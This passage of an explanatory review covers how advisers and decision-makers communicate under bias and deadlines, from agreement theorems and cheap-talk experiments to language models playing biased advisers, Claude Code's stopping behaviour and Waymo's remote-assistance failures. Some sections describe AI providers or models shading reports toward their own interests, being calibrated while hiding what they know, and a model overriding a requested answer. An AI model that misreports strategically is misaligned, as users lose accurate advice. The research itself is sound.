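| within 0.05 in 95% of cases | 8,000 | 16,000 | about 400 |

"Enough cases" can be a very large number. For estimates, it grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion in the second row.

### When agreement is also accurate

Two honest partners can agree on a probability without learning everything their combined information would show. Suppose a street floods if exactly one of two gates is open, and each gate is equally likely to be open or shut. The engineer sees one gate and the official sees the other. Both put the chance of a flood at 1/2, so they agree immediately, although they could be certain if they told each other what they saw.

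Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, because almost any small change in the probabilities would make the first estimate reveal what its speaker saw. But the listener may have to notice tiny differences between possible estimates. In a dice example from the LessWrong review, these estimates range from 16.4% to 17.0%, so rounding to whole percentages would lose nearly all of the information.

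Confident agreement can mislead too. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) describes a case in which the partners agree from the start on a probability of either 10% or 90%, although their combined information would settle the question. They favor the wrong answer one time in ten and have no reason to keep talking.

In both cases, each partner holds a fact that tells them nothing without the other's. (In the second, the 10% or 90% comes from a coin flip that both have seen.) *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that under the "rectangle substitutes" condition, which rules out such cases, any exchange that produces agreement also produces accuracy. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that whenever the combined data would allow a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one partner can also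 beat that guess using only their own data, if only slightly. The two gates don't satisfy this assumption.

Linear prediction rules pass this test, and partners who use them can end up at least as accurate as the best linear rule for their combined data without sharing any of it. Collina and colleagues also prove that the back-and-forth is necessary, because in some cases no formula for combining the two partners' first predictions does as well.

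Without such conditions, agreement is a poor signal to stop. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems where the partners immediately agree on a bad action, even though exchanging a few well-chosen bits would solve the problem. If the best conversation takes four bits, the agreed action may be worth only 1/4 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Waiting until the agreement can no longer change guarantees at least that much, but it may take longer than reporting every observation in full.

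Their alternative is to sort each partner's possible observations into groups beforehand, so the partners only have to name the group. The length of this conversation doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, but it grows exponentially with the length of the best conversation. The method therefore suits problems that a very short exchange could solve.

### Three or four turns

The general bounds guarantee almost nothing for a conversation of four messages. Setting 1/(δε²) equal to 4 gives no assurance that the estimates will come within 0.5 of each other. The proof can be tightened, because a constant guess already has an average squared error of at most 1/4. Four messages then guarantee estimates within 0.5 of each other with probability 75%, which is still too weak to be useful.

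How the partners' facts combine matters much more. If the flood is the sum of two independent amounts, rainfall known only to the engineer and snowmelt known only to the official, the engineer's first estimate reveals the rainfall. The official can then reply with the exact answer. In the example with the two gates, exchanging even a thousand estimates would add no information.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in between. In the valley example, the probability of a flood would start at 50% and depend on three yes-or-no facts. The engineer knows the first and third, and the official knows the second. The facts shift the probability by 20, 15 and 10 percentage points, and the direction of each shift depends on that fact and any earlier ones. Each estimate then reveals exactly one more fact.

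| Estimates exchanged | Squared error above the minimum | Correct flood forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0725 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.0325 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 70% |
| 3 | 0 | 72.5% |

The forecasts in the last column are a new calculation from the same example. The second message improves the estimate but can't change a yes-or-no forecast, because a 15-point shift never outweighs a 20-point one. If the partners announce only "flood" or "no flood", they keep repeating the first fact and stay at 70%. So the value of another turn depends on the decision as well as the facts.

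The estimates must also be free of distortion. When Shi and colleagues made small neural networks overstate their confidence in a maze task, results got worse from round to round.

### A provider with interests of its own

All these agreement protocols assume that each side reports what it believes, which a good track record doesn't prove. With a bias of 1/12, the strategic engineer's single message amounts to an estimate of either 1/6 or 2/3. The state averages 2/3 across the cases where the engineer reports 2/3, so the engineer is perfectly calibrated while hiding most of what they know. An official with no information of their own would agree with the estimate immediately.

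*Collaborative Prediction* sets a stricter standard that could expose this. A model's predictions must be at least as accurate as those of a set of benchmark rules that use the same data. But only someone with access to that data can run the comparison.

Competition between providers may help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who talks with several models over multiple rounds. Each provider fixes in advance how its model will converse, and the user knows these rules. Suppose that some weighted average of the providers' interests matches the user's to within ε, and that a perfectly aligned model could tell the user the best action. Then, in every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with that aligned model.

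For example, a doctor may consult several models, each favouring a different company's drugs. If the doctor did much worse than with an aligned model, a switch to aligned behaviour would raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, so the situation could not be an equilibrium.

In the valley, two engineers with biases of b and −b satisfy the condition exactly. The average of their payoffs is

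½[−(a − θ − b)² − (a − θ + b)²] = −(a − θ)² − b²,

which is the official's own payoff minus a constant. Two engineers who both want larger evacuations don't satisfy it, because no weighted average of their biases is zero. The result also relies on the providers' commitment to fixed rules, which the engineer in the earlier sections could not make.

### Running out of time

If a deadline cuts off an honest conversation, the partners can still use their latest estimates. In the levee example, the official's squared error, averaged over the nine possible weak sections, is 0.167 after the engineer's first message. It falls to 0.139 after the third message and to 0.130 after the fifth, when the official knows everything relevant.

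A known deadline should still change what honest partners say. If the engineer has time for only one message, "1/3" gives the official no information, while "the weak section is in the first third" reduces the average error to 0.130. Both partners want the engineer to send the more informative message, so the shorter deadline creates no conflict between them.

A person may also stop at a moment the model can't predict. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) handles this by treating each round as if it were the last. The person proposes a set of possible answers, and the AI system replies with its own set. The user can limit how often, counting every round, the system leaves out a correct answer that the person had included, for instance to no more than 5% of cases. The method adjusts the system's sets as true answers arrive,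 and it needs neither agreement nor numerical estimates from the person.

In strategic talk, an ending does more damage when it is expected than when it is a surprise. With a bias of 0.256, if the engineer was counting on the usual odds of a second call, the first message of the two-round conversation lowers the official's loss from 0.0833 to 0.0784 even if the line then fails. If the engineer knows beforehand that there will be no second call, the message conveys nothing.

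## What has been measured when people and AI consult under time pressure

The models assume that advisers work out everything that will follow from each message. Real advisers think less far ahead, misunderstand questions and keep the other party waiting. The experiments and company records below give some idea of how much each of these matters, though none involves both a biased adviser and a deadline.

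### People as biased advisers

In laboratory tests of cheap talk, volunteers play a game for money. One volunteer sees a number and sends a message about it to another, who then chooses an action. The second volunteer earns most by matching the number, while the first usually earns most if the action is somewhat higher than the number.

In the newest experiments, reported in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2025), the players' interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes agreed. Some senders deceived the other player even when their interests agreed. There was more miscommunication than in earlier experiments, although some participants seemed reluctant to lie. So an official can't be sure that an engineer will answer honestly, even when the official knows the engineer has no bias.

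In an earlier experiment, Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, confirmed the theory's prediction that less information gets through as interests diverge. But their senders also revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, which economists call *overcommunication*. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same with Taiwanese volunteers, in games with three and five possible states.

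The two main explanations are that people may dislike lying or may think only a few steps ahead. Lafky, Lai and Lim describe the second as reasoning that starts from an honest report, with each further step removing some but not all of its honesty.

In the valley with a bias of 1/12, each step of reasoning adds another 1/12 to the engineer's exaggeration or to the official's discount. Exact reports fail in equilibrium because these steps never end. But if both people stop after the same number of steps, the official learns the exact state. If one goes a step further, the official's action is off by 1/12 and the loss is 0.0069. A gap of two steps leaves a loss of 0.0278, the same as the best single message in equilibrium. (This ignores the ends of the scale.) The official may therefore do better with an engineer who reasons only a few steps than with a perfect strategist, provided the official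 can guess roughly where the engineer stops.

According to a summary in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), human listeners give too much weight to biased messages in some experiments and too little weight to useful information in others.

A mediator seems to help both real people and idealized ones. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) reports that in a laboratory experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim, mediation made senders who had seen different states more likely to send different messages, and the listener earned more.

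None of these experiments tests Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, and it is unclear whether anyone has. They also don't establish whether extra rounds or time limits change how much people reveal. A direct test would need many conversations because the gains are small compared with the spread of the errors. If everyone played the equilibrium perfectly, an experimenter who compared only average losses at a bias of 1/12 would need about 3,000 one-message conversations and 3,000 two-round conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At a bias of 0.256, about 700 of each would be enough, but fewer than 30 of the two-round conversations would reach the second message.

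### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) also put eight language models in the engineer's role. It gave them the same payoffs as in the valley, along with a state and a bias, and collected 39,569 messages. Each model sent one message per state. A statistical procedure took the official's place and estimated the state from each message, based on how that model's other messages related to the truth.

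The table shows how much the messages revealed. A value of 0 means the messages carried no information, and 1 means they placed the state in the correct twentieth of the scale. The measured values exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
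| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. They typically reported the state plus their bias, rather than dividing the scale into intervals. With a bias of 0.12, for example, a model given a state of 0.40 would report 0.52. An engineer thinking one step ahead of a trusting official would do the same. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

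An official who knows about this habit can subtract the bias and learn the state almost exactly. One who takes the models' reports at face value is in effect fully delegating the decision, and loses b². At a bias of 0.12, that loss is 0.0144, still less than the 0.0352 left by a strategic engineer's equilibrium message.

The habit may not last, since a model that expected the official to subtract 0.12 could add 0.24 instead. But the test didn't reward this, because the simulated official learned from each model's own messages and would have subtracted 0.24 just as easily. Vagueness would also have hurt the model, since with a bias of 0.12 its loss is 0.0496 with the two-interval message and 0.0144 with an exact report. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results can't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them.

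When asked for the equilibrium and told how many intervals it had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

To test whether they were calculating or just complying, the models were also asked for an interval count that no equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the request in 9% to 35% of its messages, stating an interval from the true equilibrium instead. No other model did this in more than 2% of its messages at any bias. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been calculating the intervals or just filling in a known formula.

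The study also shows that automatic measurement can mislead. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval code in 80% of its messages when given the correct hint, but the original software confused interval numbers with states and scored this as a crude two-interval code. Only a direct check of the message text revealed the error.

In this test, a stated conflict of interest hardly limited what the models disclosed. A second round would have added little, because the first message already revealed the state.

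### Advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested AI advice under time pressure, where the limit was people's time and attention. The adviser had no interests of its own and made mistakes at random, so the experiments do not test the two-round equilibrium.

Online volunteers played doctors who had to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. One group of volunteers saw the advice together with the question. A second group had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. A third got a random mixture, including some questions with no advice, and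 a fourth got no advice.

To create time pressure, a clock counted down 60 seconds for each patient, though people could take longer. In the first experiment, 159 volunteers worked with and without the clock in alternating five-minute blocks. The last column shows how often they gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

| When people saw advice | Score, no clock | Seconds, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds, clock | Poor advice followed, clock |
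|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.58 | 63 | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| With the question | 0.74 | 48 | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| After answering | 0.75 | 65 | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |
| Random mixture | 0.70 | 61 | 0.65 | 44 | 65% |

Under time pressure, asking people to answer before seeing the advice added 17 seconds per patient and raised the score by only 0.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Those seconds matter if patients are queuing. Dividing average scores by average times gives about 1.1 points a minute for people who saw the advice at once and 0.8 for those who answered first, slightly less than for people with no advice. The delay can be worth accepting when there is only one patient and a minute to spare, because nobody else needs the time.

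The first experiment did not reliably show that the clock made people follow bad advice more often. Its design made this hard to detect, because volunteers who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was gone. In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of 316 new volunteers either a clock for the whole 20 minutes or no clock.

This time, people who saw the advice with the question followed poor advice significantly more often under time pressure. They were also faster than people who answered before seeing it, while scores were similar across the three groups that received advice. Without time pressure, the order of advice and answer made no reliable difference to speed, accuracy or reliance on the advice.

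Copying the AI did little harm on average because it scored better than unaided people. Copying a biased or less accurate adviser would do more harm.

People also differed in how much they copied, and those who followed poor advice more often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, the people who copied less did better than either unaided people or the AI alone, but the others did not. A system could therefore ask frequent copiers to answer first and save time with everyone else, but Swaroop and colleagues have only suggested this.

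Earlier studies had mixed results. Swaroop and colleagues' review describes a study by Rastogi and colleagues, which found that people given more time moved further from the AI's recommendation towards their own judgement. Cao and colleagues found that time pressure could raise or lower people's reliance on advice given after they had answered, depending on the task and when the pressure began. Asking experts for an independent answer first may make them pay too little attention to good advice, because they have already put effort into their own answer.

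### Long conversations with language models

A language model may do worse with the same information if it arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, using simulated users who either gave a complete request at once or revealed it over several turns. Performance dropped in the longer conversations by an average of 39% according to the abstract, or 35% according to the paper's opening figure.

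The drop came mostly from a loss of reliability, meaning that the same model did well in one run and badly in another, and only slightly from a loss of ability. When a model went wrong early in a conversation, it usually failed to recover. A person in a hurry therefore has good reason to collect all the details first and send them in one message.

The models had no reason to mislead anyone, so the limit was understanding. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and how models read them, rather than a lack of ability. Their method for closing this gap made the drop much smaller in a range of models. Other researchers have tried resetting the conversation when a model becomes uncertain, and training models with rewards for abstaining (work cited in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*,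 2026).

The 39% figure is out of date because it describes models from May 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. It is also not a reason for models to avoid asking questions. The simulated users would have had to supply the missing details at some point, and a model that guesses them makes the kind of early mistake that is hard to undo.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the answer could change and how long it takes to arrive. Suppose a coding assistant sees two ways to read a request and thinks the more likely one has an 80% chance of being right. If a wrong guess would waste 20 minutes, asking saves four minutes on average, before counting the wait for an answer. The question is therefore worth asking when the user is at the keyboard, but not when they are at lunch, unless the assistant has other work to do in the meantime.

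### Coding agents that stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often this choice comes up in real work. It draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI models, including Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Most of the interactions date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude sorted them into categories.

Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile of these times rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The times don't include the wait for a person's reply.

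The agent stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons the agent stopped and the most common reasons people interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
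| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Most of these stops concern facts or preferences that the person knows and the agent doesn't. The agent asks for approval in only about one in nine. Anthropic adds that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. The figures are counts of questions, so they don't show how many answers changed the result.

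By default, Claude Code needs a person to approve each action, so an unanswered request holds up the work. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

Experienced users still pay attention, though. They interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This saves their time, which is the scarce resource here, but it works only if they notice a mistake before the agent does something irreversible.

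Among Anthropic's business customers, whose software calls the models directly, people took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is hard when there are hundreds. Only 0.8% of all actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person short of time could focus on those and let the agent continue with the rest.

### Driverless cars that ask for help

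A driverless car can also stop and get advice from a person, which companies call *remote assistance*. The person answers a question or suggests a path but doesn't normally drive the car. The car's software determines whether to follow the advice.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, described how its staff answer questions from its cars in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. About 70 people are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one person for roughly 43 cars and about 34 paid trips an hour. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to read the question. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

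This resembles the provisional evacuation order that takes effect unless a better one arrives. Asking adds little risk if the car can act sensibly without a reply, but much more if it has to stand still in a traffic lane until somebody answers.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help from remote operators. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies questioned refused to say. They disclosed somewhat more about network delays and what happens when contact fails.

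| Company | Time for a signal to travel one way | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.15 seconds to US staff, 0.25 to staff abroad | the car looks for a safe place to pull over |
| Motional | 0.30 seconds from the car, 0.08 to it | the car moves to a safe position if it can, and stops |
| Nuro | 0.20 seconds | the car brings itself to a safe state |
| Zoox | 0.33 seconds at worst | the car can pull over by itself |

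Senator Edward J. Markey's staff criticise the longer delays, particularly those to Waymo's workers in the Philippines. These delays would matter a great deal if people were steering the cars. But when a question takes a person several seconds to read and answer, another tenth of a second makes little difference, and whether someone is free to answer matters much more.

Tesla lets its remote staff do more than the others do. As a last resort, they can drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which may avoid the need to send someone out to it.

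### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a sudden rise in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and cars waiting for them added to the congestion.

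The San Francisco County Transportation Authority gives a harsher account in its report on a city hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city's emergency staff. It said the rise in requests had also slowed its hotline for them.

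A simple calculation shows how a queue like this can get out of hand. Suppose 70 people are on duty and each question takes one of them 30 seconds. They can answer 140 questions a minute. If 1,500 cars each ask once every five minutes, 300 questions arrive every minute and the queue grows by 160. After ten minutes, a car with a new question has to wait more than 11 minutes. (The 30 seconds and five minutes are assumptions. At the hearing, Waymo refused to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has for each remote worker.)

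On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and in different places, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. During a power cut, they all need help at once, and each car's question delays the answers to the others. The rule for a single official and engineer doesn't account for this delay. If each car followed that rule and asked whenever the answer was worth that car's own wait, the cars together would still ask too many questions.

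Stopping isn't a safe fallback for a whole fleet either, because hundreds of stopped cars can block a city where one would only be a nuisance. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to decide which car moves first, which is difficult if remote staff treat every car as a separate case.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The problem was a shortage of people's time, since the cars could identify a dark signal well enough and had no interests of their own.

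Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. It has begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It told the hearing that it was also training more of its hotline staff and sorting problems by urgency. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when the staff have too much to do, which limits the queue before it forms but means fewer rides.

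### A reply that made things worse

A quick answer does not help if it is wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating several cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, including one that involved remote assistance. In that case, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo with nobody inside stopped on the morning of 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms.

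The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

The account is preliminary, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. But the car had asked a sensible question, and there was no conflict of interest and no sign of a queue. The failure seems to have been that the worker misjudged the scene and the software accepted the worker's answer. The companies had all assured Senator Edward J. Markey's staff that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it, much as hurried volunteers copied a wrong prescription.

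The car had already stopped correctly when it asked. If no reply had come, it would probably have stayed there until the bus moved off.
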